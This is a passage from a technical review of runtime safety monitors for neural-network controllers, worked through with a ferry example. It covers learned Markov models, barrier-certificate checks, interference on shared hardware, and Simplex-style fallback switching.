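Unlike these two methods, a hidden Markov model keeps track of how a situation develops. It describes a system as a set of states, with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others, and assumes that an observer sees only noisy signs of the state. On the ferry, the hidden state could be a canoe's true position, and the sign could be the position the radar reports.

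In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learned Markov models from simulated runs and gave each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The range starts almost as wide as possible and narrows as data comes in. Suppose the range for "canoe turns towards the ferry" starts at 1% to 99% and counts as much as 10 observations. In 90 new observations, the canoe turns 9 times. The new lower limit is (10 × 0.01 + 9)/100, or 9.1%, and the upper limit is (10 × 0.99 + 9)/100, or 18.9%. Rare transitions keep wide ranges, so the training procedure collects more runs where the estimated risk is most uncertain.

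During operation, the monitor uses the readings so far to compute the highest risk of a collision within a set number of steps under any model inside the ranges. For example, if the readings imply a 60% to 80% chance that the canoe is near, and a near canoe means a 5% to 20% risk of collision, the monitor reports 16% (0.8 × 0.2), although the risk could be as low as 3% (0.6 × 0.05).

Skurka and colleagues proved that this monitor never rates the risk lower than an ideal monitor with the same readings would, provided that the real system has the same states as the model and its true probabilities lie inside the learned ranges. They also proved that the ranges converge on the true values as the data grows without limit. But a ferry company has to stop collecting data at some point, and it cannot tell from this result whether the ranges contain the true values by then. Even the ideal monitor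 cannot detect a canoe that the radar misses.

In a test with two moving robots, an ordinary Markov model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases. The model with probability ranges overestimated it in nearly all of them, as a cautious monitor should. Withholding some of the relevant variables from a simple board-game example broke the first condition, and the model with ranges then sometimes underestimated the risk too.

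The method also did better than two monitors that predicted risk directly from the readings, though the comparison is not entirely fair to one of them, which was designed for systems without random behaviour. Model size is a more serious problem. One estimate took about 20 milliseconds in a model with roughly 2,000 states, which would fit into the ferry's 100-millisecond cycle. But with about 10,000 states, all the monitors in the comparison were far from the ideal, and a case with about 20,000 states did not finish within 12 hours. A harbour with several moving boats could easily need more than 20,000 states.

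### Checking a safety certificate ahead of time

A barrier certificate is a function that gives every state of a system a number, *B*, in such a way that the numbers prove the system safe. In one common version, *B* is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. The remaining condition is that *B* must not fall too fast:

rate of change of *B* + α(*B*) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function that is zero when *B* is zero. If α(*B*) is 0.1 × *B* per second, *B* may fall by 5 per second when it is 50 and by 1 per second when it is 10. At zero it may not fall at all, so a system that meets the conditions never reaches an unsafe state.

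Finding such a function by hand is difficult, so engineers increasingly train a neural network to act as *B*. A trained network may break the conditions somewhere, and checking every state can be impractical. A satellite's position and velocity take six numbers, so a grid with 100 values for each has a trillion points, but the satellite's path might pass through only about a hundred of them. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check the certificate during operation, and only in the region the system could soon reach.

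At each step, their monitor reads the current state. It uses a model of the system's motion and the limits on its commands to calculate every state the system could reach within a set time, a region called a cone. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the monitor stops there for that step. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point where *B* is zero. The certificate networks in this study consist of many linear pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, so the conditions become linear inequalities within each piece. The monitor checks the piece containing that point, then the neighbouring pieces inside the cone. If any piece fails the conditions, the monitor triggers the fallback controller.

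The neurons are part of the certificate, and the monitor does not inspect the controller's internals. Because the cone covers every command within the limits, the monitor stays correct even if the controller is learning.

When the monitor reports no problem, the certificate's conditions are guaranteed to hold for the whole of the chosen time ahead, provided that the cone contains everything the system could do, the check of each region is exact, and the calculation finishes before the next measurement. If the ferry needs 15 seconds to stop and the monitor measures its state every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must check 15.2 seconds ahead, because one interval passes during the calculation and another before the next result. It must finish each calculation in under 0.1 seconds.

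Henzinger and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. For one certificate network, a conventional check of all states had not finished after two hours. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it checked 20 seconds ahead. In 323 runs with a larger network known to be faulty, the monitor found a violation in 5 when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

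These 181 cases can't all be counted as averted collisions, because the cone includes states that the satellite might never have visited. The cone also grows with the time ahead, so looking further ahead produces more warnings about states the system would not have reached. The method is designed to avoid missed failures and puts no limit on false alarms. If the system is already close to the boundary when the monitor finds a violation, the fallback controller may still act too late.

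### Gathering evidence against a certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method with the opposite guarantee. It limits the probability of a false alarm and does not need a model of the system's motion. The method uses a version of the barrier certificate for systems with random disturbances, in which a higher *B* is worse. *B* must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the starting value of *B*. For example, a ferry that leaves the quay with *B* at 0.02 then has at most a 2% chance of entering an unsafe state.

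The monitor tests whether *B* really does not rise on average, and it does this by betting. It starts with a stake of 1 and repeats four steps in every cycle:

1. Choose a bet λ from the changes in *B* so far.
2. Measure the new state and calculate the change δ in *B*.
3. Multiply the stake by 1 + λδ.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake has reached 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

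If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair at best, so a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With α at 5%, the threshold is therefore 20. The 5% bound holds however long the run lasts and whenever someone checks the result.

The bet may not exceed 1/*B*, because the stake could otherwise become negative. This limits how fast the stake can grow when a situation steadily worsens. If *B* starts at 0.02 and grows by 8% per cycle, the stake can also grow by at most 8% per cycle. It reaches 20 after 39 cycles at the earliest, when *B* is 0.40 and the ferry is still safe. But if *B* starts at 0.10, the stake is at most 10 when *B* reaches 1, so the ferry may be in an unsafe state before there is enough evidence for an alarm.

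Cao and colleagues first tried a valid certificate with α at 5%. From the worst of 1,000 starting points, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.9% of runs. They then tested a robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They injected faults, such as rotating the commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand sideways. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs without a monitor, and in 19 with a monitor whose alarm stopped the arm.

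That result came from a setting with a lower threshold at the start of each run, which makes early alarms easier but weakens the guarantee. The nominal α was 10%, but by the paper's formula the bound on false alarms in this setting is about 27%. With the constant threshold, for which the 10% bound holds, 40 runs ended outside the workspace instead of 19. In many of the failures the monitor missed, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

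An alarm also does not mean the system is in danger. In another test, the researchers added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, and the system did not become unsafe in any of them. The alarms were correct because the certificate no longer held, but a ferry company that stopped its ferry at each alarm would have done so unnecessarily.

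This is the least demanding certificate method for an outsider. It works with any certificate, so the monitor's developer could train one on recorded crossings and measure the ferry's state with its own sensors, and would need very little from the supplier. But an alarm might then mean only that the developer's certificate was poor from the start.

### Thresholds and delay

Four of the five methods produce a number, and the developer has to set the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. A high threshold leads to more missed failures, in which the ferry becomes unsafe and the monitor does not react. A low threshold leads to more false interventions, in which the monitor acts when nothing is wrong. The consequences of a false intervention depend on the ferry and on the monitor's authority, so the right threshold cannot be determined from the neural network alone. The fifth method, the certificate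 check of Henzinger and colleagues, has no such threshold because it only determines whether the conditions hold, but its developer has to choose how far ahead it checks.

Developers usually set the threshold using recordings, and they need many of them. If a monitor raises no false alarm in 300 crossings, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% per crossing, at 95% confidence. The same limit on missed failures would require 300 dangerous encounters, which hardly any ferry will have on record, so most would have to come from a simulator. The 300 cases must also be separate encounters, because ten images a second of the same canoe amount to little more than one observation.

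The false-alarm bound of Cao and colleagues applies only to a single run, in this case one crossing, after which the stake returns to 1. If the ferry makes 60 crossings a day, a 5% bound per crossing allows an average of three false alarms a day. To keep the probability of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the operator could divide α by 60, which raises the threshold from 20 to 1,200. In the example where *B* starts at 0.02 and climbs steadily, the stake is at most 50 when *B* reaches 1, so the alarm would probably come too late.

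The NASA engineers found that even a correct alarm is useless if it leaves too little time to act. At 6 knots, the ferry covers 12 metres in the 39 cycles that the evidence takes to build up, and another 23 metres if it then slows evenly to a stop over 15 seconds. The monitor therefore has to start detecting the problem at least 35 metres from the canoe, and further away once calculation and the handover to the fallback controller are included. A test that counts any alarm before the collision as a success would overstate how useful the monitor is.

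### Changed conditions

A monitor that worked in its trials may fail in weather that the trials did not include, and a single failure rate can hide this. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. The component under test can run in "shadow mode", where its judgements have no effect on the vehicle, and each success or failure is added to the record for the conditions at the time.

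Each record includes the uncertainty that remains after *n* observations, which is typically 2/(*n* + 2) for a safe-or-unsafe judgement. With 1,998 observations in clear weather the uncertainty is 0.1%, and with 8 in fog it is 20%. Pooling all 2,006 gives 0.1% again, which no longer shows how few observations were made in fog. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of people, cars and other objects in driving images, and found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. They assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each set of conditions and that the system can tell which conditions it is in, but neither is certain on a ferry when fog is just beginning to form.

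A change in the system affects each method's guarantee differently. Suppose the ferry company adds a second battery and the ferry takes longer to stop. The cone in the method of Henzinger and colleagues is then too small, and its reports of safety are not guaranteed until someone corrects the model of the ferry's motion. A Markov model has the same problem if the new probabilities lie outside its learned ranges. The betting method has no model of the motion to go out of date, and its purpose is to detect when a certificate no longer fits the real system. But it detects the change only after the ferry has behaved differently for some time.

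### When the monitor itself is retrained

Haugen foresaw that the monitor might also keep learning, so that one adaptive algorithm would verify another. Such a monitor could come to accept unsafe behaviour as normal. For example, a monitor might learn that the ferry passes other boats at an average distance of 50 metres, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and raise an alarm at three standard deviations below the average, or 35 metres. If the navigation system's own learning then made the ferry pass 10 centimetres closer every day, the average distance would reach that limit after 150 days, provided the limit stayed fixed. But if the monitor recalculated the normal distance from the last 30 days, the ferry would always be only about 1.5 metres closer than normal, and the monitor would raise no alarm before a collision.

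Cao and colleagues avoid this by keeping the certificate fixed during a run and retraining it only between runs. If they retrained it during a run, a change in *B* could come from the retraining instead of the ferry, and the bound on false alarms would no longer apply. They also kept the controller fixed, but the mathematics does not seem to require that, because the test checks only whether *B* rises on average. The method might therefore suit the case that worried Haugen, a fixed monitor beside a controller that learns.

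In the test where 47% of runs had raised an alarm without any becoming unsafe, the researchers retrained the certificate between runs and the alarms stopped. That was the right remedy there, but an engineer on a ferry who retrains the certificate after each alarm could also stop alarms that correctly signal a problem with the navigation system. Cao and colleagues warn that a low alarm rate does not prove a certificate valid.

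NASA engineers tried to install a model that calculated 45 structural loads at 20 places on the aircraft as an onboard safety monitor. It needed more memory than the flight computer had, so they used it in the control room instead. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough on board even if it had fit. During the test programme, the engineers kept adjusting the model's limits to match measurements from earlier flights, and on the aircraft each adjustment would have meant changing the flight control software and testing it again. The problem is worse for a neural network, because retraining can change its response to every situation, including those it handled correctly before.

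## Interference through shared computers and networks

Even if NASA's loads model had fit into the flight computer's memory, it would have shared that computer with the flight control software. A monitor that shares a computer with the controller can slow it down, delay its commands or overwrite its data, even if the monitor is only authorized to write to a log.

### Freedom from interference

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, two components have "freedom from interference" if no failure in one can spread to the other and violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard groups interference under timing, memory and exchange of information. One program may block another or use up its processor time. It may overwrite the other's data. Messages between programs may arrive late, damaged, twice, out of order or not at all.

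A monitor can work exactly as its developer intended and still interfere with the controller by delaying it. The mistake then lies in how the integrator combined the two. Freedom from interference does not make two systems independent. If a frozen camera gives wrong data to both a ferry's navigation system and its monitor, both fail even though neither has interfered with the other.

### Processor time

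Suppose one of the ferry's computers runs a task that controls the speed of the thrusters. The task starts every 10 milliseconds, needs 6 milliseconds of processor time and must finish within 10. The ferry company then installs the monitor on the same computer. One inference (a single run of the neural network) takes 5 milliseconds, and the processor cannot interrupt it. If an inference begins just before the control task is due, the control task waits 5 milliseconds, runs for 6 and finishes after 11, missing its deadline.

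Giving the control task a higher priority does not prevent the overrun, because priority only determines which program runs next once the processor is free. The average load does not reveal the problem either. At ten inferences a second, the monitor uses 5% of the processor's time and the control task 60%, so the processor is idle for more than a third of the time. The overrun happens only when an inference starts less than a millisecond before the control task is due, so a short trial could easily miss it.

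The monitor's developer could split the inference into two pieces of 2.5 milliseconds and let the control task run between them. The control task would then finish within 8.5 milliseconds. But to choose the pieces, an outside developer needs the controller's deadlines and running times, which only the supplier can provide.

### Delay and phase margin

A command can meet every software deadline and still arrive too late for the machine it controls. Control engineers use the phase margin to describe how much extra delay a loop can tolerate.

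When the ferry's bow swings regularly from side to side, the sensors measure each swing, and the controller and thrusters correct it after a short lag. Engineers express the lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full swing. At 180 degrees the correction is half a swing late, so it pushes the bow further in the direction it is already going. The harm depends on how strong the correction is. Most loops respond strongly to slow swings and weakly to fast ones, and at the crossover frequency the correction is as strong as the swing. If the lag at that frequency reaches 180 degrees, the swinging sustains itself, and with any more lag it usually grows. The phase margin is 180 degrees minus the lag at the crossover frequency.

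A delay of τ seconds adds ω × τ radians of phase lag at a frequency of ω radians per second. If the crossover frequency is 10 radians per second, a delay of 20 milliseconds adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. A loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees would have about 34 degrees left. It would still be stable, but it would overshoot more and tolerate less change from a worn thruster or an unusually heavy load.

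Delay affects slower loops less. A ferry turns slowly, so its heading loop might have a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second, where the same 20 milliseconds would add only 0.6 degrees of phase lag. A command that arrives ten cycles late, a full second, would add 29 degrees. A small delay therefore threatens the thrusters' speed control more than the steering. A designer who knows about a constant delay can allow for it, for example by lowering the gain. If the ferry company adds the monitor three years after delivery, the supplier has had no chance to allow for the delay, which is also unlikely to be constant.

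### Memory and graphics processors

A developer can avoid competition for time on the main processor by running the monitor on a graphics processor (GPU). But on the compact chips that many vehicles use, the GPU and the main processor often share the main memory. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) identifies this sharing as a source of interference on the Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia chip for embedded systems.

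*Ripple* (2026) measured the effect on a newer Nvidia chip, the GB10. The main processor read from memory in a chain, so that each read had to finish before the next could begin. A read took 126 nanoseconds on average without the GPU's traffic and 284 nanoseconds with it. A chain of calculations that used no memory ran just as fast with the traffic, so the processor itself had not slowed down.

*PairSight* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the running time of an operation on a shared GPU:

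T ≈ T_compute + N × (L + Q)

Here *N* is the number of times the operation must fetch data from main memory because the data is not in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. *L* is the normal time for a fetch, and *Q* is the extra wait the other program causes. The same reasoning applies to the control task on the ferry's main processor. Suppose the task spends 4 of its 6 milliseconds on calculation and the other 2 on about 16,000 memory reads. If the monitor's traffic slows each read as much as in the GB10 test, the reads take 4.5 milliseconds and the whole task takes 8.5. The task still meets its deadline, but with 1.5 milliseconds to spare instead of 4. This estimate is pessimistic because most programs can do other work during some of their reads.

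In another test in *Ripple*, the main processor could read about 150 gigabytes per second while the GPU's data fit into the GPU's own 24-megabyte cache, but only about 85 once the data no longer fit. A monitor with a small network may therefore disturb the controller far less than one with a large network. The tests also showed that the system accepted a limit on the processor's clock speed but did not apply it. An integrator who relies on such a setting as a safeguard has to measure whether it works.

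The ferry's navigation system runs neural networks, so it may also compete with the monitor for the GPU. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports tests of several image networks running at once on small Nvidia boards. The total time spent launching GPU work and rescheduling CPU threads grew with the number of processes.

Giving each program its own share of the GPU's cores only partly prevents interference. *PairSight* traced most of the remaining interference to the shared cache and main memory. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) instead controlled when programs could use the Xavier's GPU, and two of its strategies isolated the programs' GPU operations from each other. Waiting for access slowed down applications that use the GPU and the main processor together. The study did not examine interference between the GPU and the main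 processor.

### Networks, power and faulty writes

Suppose the navigation computer sends the monitor ten camera images a second. An uncompressed colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels is about 2.8 megabytes and takes 22 milliseconds to send at one gigabit per second. Although the images use only 22% of the link's capacity, a thruster command that queues right behind one at the same port arrives 22 milliseconds late, slightly more than the delay in the phase-margin example.

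If the port sends commands ahead of images, a command waits only for the packet already being sent, which takes about 12 microseconds. But a faulty monitor could still delay or block commands by flooding the network with messages marked as urgent.

The integrator can also set the amount of monitoring traffic in advance. Smaili (2004), in *Real time monitoring for the time triggered architecture*, proposed sorting monitoring data into types and calculating before monitoring starts how much of each type the system can collect in a given interval, even in the worst case. Monitoring still causes interference, but the interference is predictable, so the supplier can account for it in the design.

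Even on a separate computer, the monitor can interfere with the controller if the two computers share a power supply or a cabinet. Heat from a GPU under load can make the controller's processor overheat and lower its clock speed. At 60% of normal speed, the 6-millisecond control task takes 10 milliseconds, which leaves no time in reserve. A sudden rise in the monitor's current can also pull down the supply voltage and restart the controller.

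A monitor that can write to the controller's memory could do more direct harm. If a programming error in the monitor changed the heading set point from 90 degrees to 9, the controller would turn the ferry and accurately follow the wrong heading. Operating systems can prevent most such errors by giving each program its own area of memory, but any area that both programs can write to remains exposed.

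### The probe effect

Some monitors need data that the controller does not normally publish, such as a network's internal activations. The supplier has to add code to record the data, which changes the behaviour of the program being observed. Engineers call this the probe effect. If the added code takes 2 microseconds and sits in a loop that runs 1,000 times per cycle, the ferry's 6-millisecond control task takes 8 milliseconds. Removing the code later changes the timing again, so the program no longer matches the one that was tested.

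*Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2012) sets out four constraints for monitors of highly critical systems such as aircraft controls. NASA funded the development of the tool the paper describes, and Alwyn Goodloe of NASA was a co-author.

- The monitor must not change the target system's behaviour, unless that system has violated its specification.
- It must not make it onerous to certify the target system again.
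- It must not interfere with the target system's timing.
- It must not exceed what the vehicle can spare in size, weight and power.

*Towards Automotive Software Health Management SHM* applied the same constraints to cars and also required fixed upper limits on the monitor's running time and memory.

The constraints are a strong reason not to add code to a certified controller, so Pike and colleagues had the monitor read the program's existing variables at fixed times. However, such a monitor can read at the wrong moment. In their example, a variable should repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1. If the monitor skips the second 0, it reads the correct sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 as 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raises a false alarm. If it reads the first 1 twice, it reads the faulty sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 as 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and misses the fault.

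A shared clock and a fixed schedule prevent these false alarms, but the monitor can still miss a fault if the program happens to have the right values at every reading. An outsider can't arrange a common schedule without the supplier's help. The clock can also become a single point of failure. Pike and colleagues acknowledged that this was true of their flight tests on a small-scale aircraft, where one hardware clock synchronised all the monitors.

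Their tool, Copilot, turns a short specification into a monitor written in C. NASA has used it on experimental drones and rovers. The generated code has no loops and uses a fixed amount of memory, so its running time is easier to bound than that of most software. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that tries to prove that each generated monitor matches its specification and cannot crash. While developing the checker, Scott, Perez and colleagues found several errors in Copilot, including unsafe uses of memory, and Copilot's developers have since fixed them. The proof does not cover the monitor's timing, which the integrator still has to analyse on the actual computer.

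### Partitions and hypervisors

Partitioning gives each program a fixed share of a computer. In every 10-millisecond period, the ferry's computer could reserve 6 milliseconds for thruster control and 3 for the monitor, leaving 1 unused. The monitor's 5-millisecond inference would take two periods, and the processor would have to be able to interrupt it. Separate memory areas would prevent either program from overwriting the other's data. The programs would still compete for the cache and for access to main memory unless the computer divided these too.

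A hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one computer, can enforce such divisions. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety in deep-learning-powered autonomous systems* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes using one to separate neural networks from safety-critical software on a single chip. The networks were treated as untrustworthy and ran under Linux in a "rich domain". A "safe domain" contained a simple fallback controller and a monitor with fixed rules, and only this domain controlled the motors. The hypervisor can divide the cache between the domains and reserve memory bandwidth. On a small rover, the domains exchanged data through two buffers, each write-only for one domain and read-only for the other. An error in the rich domain therefore could not overwrite the safe domain's data or command a motor directly.

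The neural network in this design was the controller. On the ferry, the learned monitor could run in the rich domain, where it could not disturb the thruster control. But the navigation system's own networks also need a large operating system and probably a GPU. If they ran in the same domain, they would compete with the monitor again, so the ferry would need a third domain or a second computer.

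Nesti and colleagues first tested the design on a motorised pendulum that has to stay upright, with a new command every 4 milliseconds. Each step they timed in the safe domain took less than 4 microseconds. In 10,000 measurements, a full exchange with the rich domain, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so even the slowest met the limit by about 0.02 milliseconds. However, 10,000 cycles amount to only 40 seconds of operation, and a longer run could well contain a slower exchange. To handle this, the monitor checks whether the network's output is fresh and can switch to the fallback controller if it is not.

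The rover and the ferry's navigation system both had a 100-millisecond cycle. Sending a small message to the other domain and back took 10 microseconds or less in more than 99% of 10,000 trials, which is negligible compared with the cycle.

These results show that an isolated system can be fast enough. Nesti and colleagues did not measure the same systems without isolation, so how much interference it prevented is unknown. Their networks were also small and ran on the main processor, so the tests don't cover networks running on a GPU. Three of the researchers declared ties to Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor. The team acknowledges that the rover's safe domain took up two of the four processor cores, and that they had to assign every sensor and network port to one domain or the other, which made design and testing harder.

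### Separate hardware and read-only connections

A monitor on its own hardware does not compete for the controller's processor, cache or memory. Developers of aircraft monitors often use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) recommends one to avoid this competition. Moving data from the processor to the chip still takes time. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) describes limiting this delay by checking only the traffic on the bus, the shared line that connects a computer's components.

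NASA's R2U2 monitor combines both ideas. It checks timed rules, such as one that forbids an aircraft from drawing more than 50 amperes from its battery for over 30 seconds, and uses a small probability model to work out which component is at fault. Schumann, Rozier and colleagues designed a version for the Swift, an electric aircraft with a 13-metre wingspan, and describe it in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*. They required it to be "unobtrusive", which meant nearly the same as Pike and colleagues' four constraints. R2U2 ran on an FPGA and only read from the aircraft's existing communication lines, so the engineers did not have to modify the flight software.

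A read-only connection limits what the monitor can observe. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, explained that the software under observation must publish a record R2U2 can read, and that the capacity of a serial link had limited what they could monitor in earlier projects. On the ferry, a passive bus tap, which listens to a line without sending anything, could provide sensor readings and thruster commands, but not the navigation network's internal activations unless the supplier published them. A tap is also a physical part on a critical cable, and a bad one can weaken the signal. Like a tap, a one-way data gateway between computer networks prevents the monitor from sending anything back.

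Engineers have also added R2U2 to a machine already in service, much as the ferry company might add its monitor years after delivery. Robonaut2, a NASA robot on the International Space Station, had developed faults that stopped its joints until an operator on the ground found the cause. *Embedding runtime verification post-deployment for real-time health management of safety-critical systems* describes how the engineers fitted R2U2 into the unused part of an FPGA that controlled a joint, where it provably did not interfere with the joint's control. The spare circuits were enough for R2U2's rules, but a neural network that interprets camera images would need far more space.

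Another version, described in *Unobtrusive Software and System Health Management with R2U2 on a parallel MIMD Coprocessor*, runs on a separate processor with 16 or 64 cores and reads the target system's memory directly, which avoids adding code or putting extra load on the main processor. But its reads still use shared memory, so given the GB10 measurements, an integrator should check whether they slow the controller.

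Engineers isolate R2U2 more strictly on some vehicles than on others. On the Swift it could only read, while on another NASA platform it may also publish messages to the shared bus. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) places R2U2 beside a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft. R2U2 typically runs once or ten times a second, and its output operates a switch that can replace the network with a fallback component. Separate hardware still prevents R2U2 from slowing the network down, but an incorrect output can now change where the aircraft goes.

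## Interference through commands

How badly a wrong judgement can disturb the crossing depends on the monitor's authority, which the ferry example has so far left open.

### Levels of authority

| Authority | Effect of a false intervention |
|---|---|
| Record | None during the crossing, but an engineer may later "repair" a navigation system that had no fault |
| Warn the supervisor ashore | None, unless the supervisor acts on the warning |
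| Limit or correct commands | The thrusters push less, or in another direction, than the situation requires |
| Switch to a fallback controller | The ferry abandons its manoeuvre, perhaps halfway round another boat |
| Stop | The ferry comes to rest wherever it happens to be |

A missed failure has the same direct effect at every level, because the unsafe command reaches the thrusters as if the ferry had no monitor. False interventions generally have worse effects towards the bottom of the table, where nobody can notice the mistake before the ferry reacts.

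A monitor can cause harm by limiting a command. Suppose wind pushes the ferry towards a pier, and the navigation system commands the 60% of full thrust needed to hold it off. If the monitor misclassifies this unusually strong command as a fault and caps it at 40%, the ferry drifts into the pier.

The cap can also make the ship overshoot its heading after the monitor lifts it. Many controllers add up their error over time so that a steady wind does not leave the ship permanently off its heading. If the controller adds 1% of full thrust each second for every degree of error, an error of 3 degrees that persists for 20 seconds adds 60%. Once the cap is gone, the thrusters apply all of it and the bow swings past its set point. Engineers call this windup and know how to prevent it, but the controller needs a signal that something has overruled its commands.

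### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for a monitor that can take over is the Simplex architecture. It combines a main controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on an aviation standard, traces the design to work from 1998 and to Lui Sha, who described the idea in 2001 as using "simplicity to control complexity".

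The decision module does not have to determine whether the main controller's command is correct. It only has to determine whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe afterwards. The states from which the fallback can do so form the recoverable set. In each cycle:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state to which this command would lead by the next cycle.
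3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the command goes to the actuators unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, with *x*′ for the predicted state and *C* for the recoverable set:

*u* = *u*_main if *x*′ is in *C*, and *u* = *u*_fallback otherwise.

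The module lets through only commands that keep the ferry inside the recoverable set. If the ferry starts inside the set, it is still there when the module blocks a command, so the fallback can take over in time. This holds even if the main controller sends random commands, but it requires an accurate prediction, a correct recoverable set and a working fallback. A neural network that scores how dangerous a situation looks provides none of these, so an integrator who lets one operate the switch loses the guarantee and has to rely on the network's measured error rates.

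The module switches to the fallback too late if the recoverable set is too large, and unnecessarily if the set is too small. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculated recoverable sets for a small delivery robot. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. They describe the robot's error with two numbers, its distance from the path and its heading error, but a ferry in wind and current needs many more.

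### The time budget

The backup controller must take over before the system leaves the region in which the backup can keep it safe, as *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) puts the requirement. Real monitors need time to detect a problem and hand over control, so the condition is

detection delay + switching delay < time until the plant leaves the recoverable set.

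From 6 knots (3.1 metres per second), the ferry needs 15 seconds and 23 metres to stop. If it brakes equally hard from another speed *v*, it needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres, where *a* is its deceleration of about 0.21 metres per second squared. Suppose the navigation system steers straight at a stationary canoe *d* metres away. The fallback can still stop the ferry in time as long as the canoe is further away than the stopping distance, so the time left is

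(*d* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v*.

With the canoe 40 metres away, this gives 5.5 seconds. If the monitor needs 3.9 seconds to gather its evidence, 0.1 seconds to calculate and 1 second to reverse the thrusters, the total is 5 seconds, and the ferry stops about 1.5 metres short of the canoe.

Speed matters a great deal because stopping distance grows with its square. At 4 knots, the same 40 metres would leave 14 seconds. At 8 knots, the ferry would need 41 metres to stop and would already be outside the recoverable set. The canoe's movement matters even more. If it approaches at one metre per second, it covers 15 metres while the ferry stops, and the 5.5 seconds shrink to less than half a second.

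To avoid false alarms, developers often make a monitor wait before it reacts, and this wait uses up the same budget. In an example from He et al., a rule for a taxiing aircraft raises an alarm only if a large heading error lasts more than about ten seconds. The ferry would travel 31 metres in that time. Even one second can matter. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 held back emergency braking for one second.

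Jäger and colleagues measured how far ahead a decision module must look to keep a real robot within a metre of its path. The module ran every 50 milliseconds. In 4,000 simulated runs in which the robot moved exactly as the model predicted, looking one cycle ahead was enough, although the largest deviation was 98 centimetres. On the physical robot, the same lookahead led to deviations of up to 11 metres. Looking 10 cycles ahead still allowed three violations, all when the robot had two fallback controllers to choose from. With 15 cycles, or 0.75 seconds, the robot stayed within 69 centimetres of its path in all 70 interventions, but that result is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 4%.

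The mathematics was correct but left out wheel slip and motor delays. By looking further ahead, the module compensated for this by switching earlier, and therefore more often than an accurate model would require. The module's running time was a small but variable part of the budget, averaging 0.03 milliseconds with a maximum of 4.1 milliseconds, and the budget has to allow for the maximum.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

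A safety filter leaves the main controller in charge and changes its command as little as possible. It can use a barrier certificate, a function *B* that must not fall too fast as the system approaches danger. In every cycle, the filter looks for the command closest to the main controller's proposal among those that meet this condition.

In a simplified version for the ferry, *B* is the distance to the canoe, and the filter lets it fall by at most 5% per second. The filter does nothing until the ferry is 62 metres away. It then limits the ferry to 2 metres per second at 40 metres and 1 metre per second at 20 metres. A Simplex switch would let the ferry continue at full speed until it was 23 metres away, plus the distance it covers during the delays, and then order a full stop. The filter is gentler but intervenes much earlier, so in a busy harbour it would slow the ferry for many boats that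 the navigation system was going to avoid anyway.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares the two methods on an object moving along a line. The Simplex switch jumps from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the filter intervenes gradually. In one Simplex version, the backup path crossed the safety limit, and the paper proposes a buffer around the switching region as a remedy.

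A filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and for some systems it is hard to guarantee that the calculation will finish in time. There may also be no solution if the thrusters are too weak or two constraints conflict. The integrator therefore needs a fallback even with a filter.

A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the fallback as the danger grows. This avoids sudden jumps, but the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the navigation system steers left to pass a canoe and the fallback steers right, an equal blend steers the ferry into the canoe. Jäger and colleagues mention such cancellation as one reason blended control is hard to verify.

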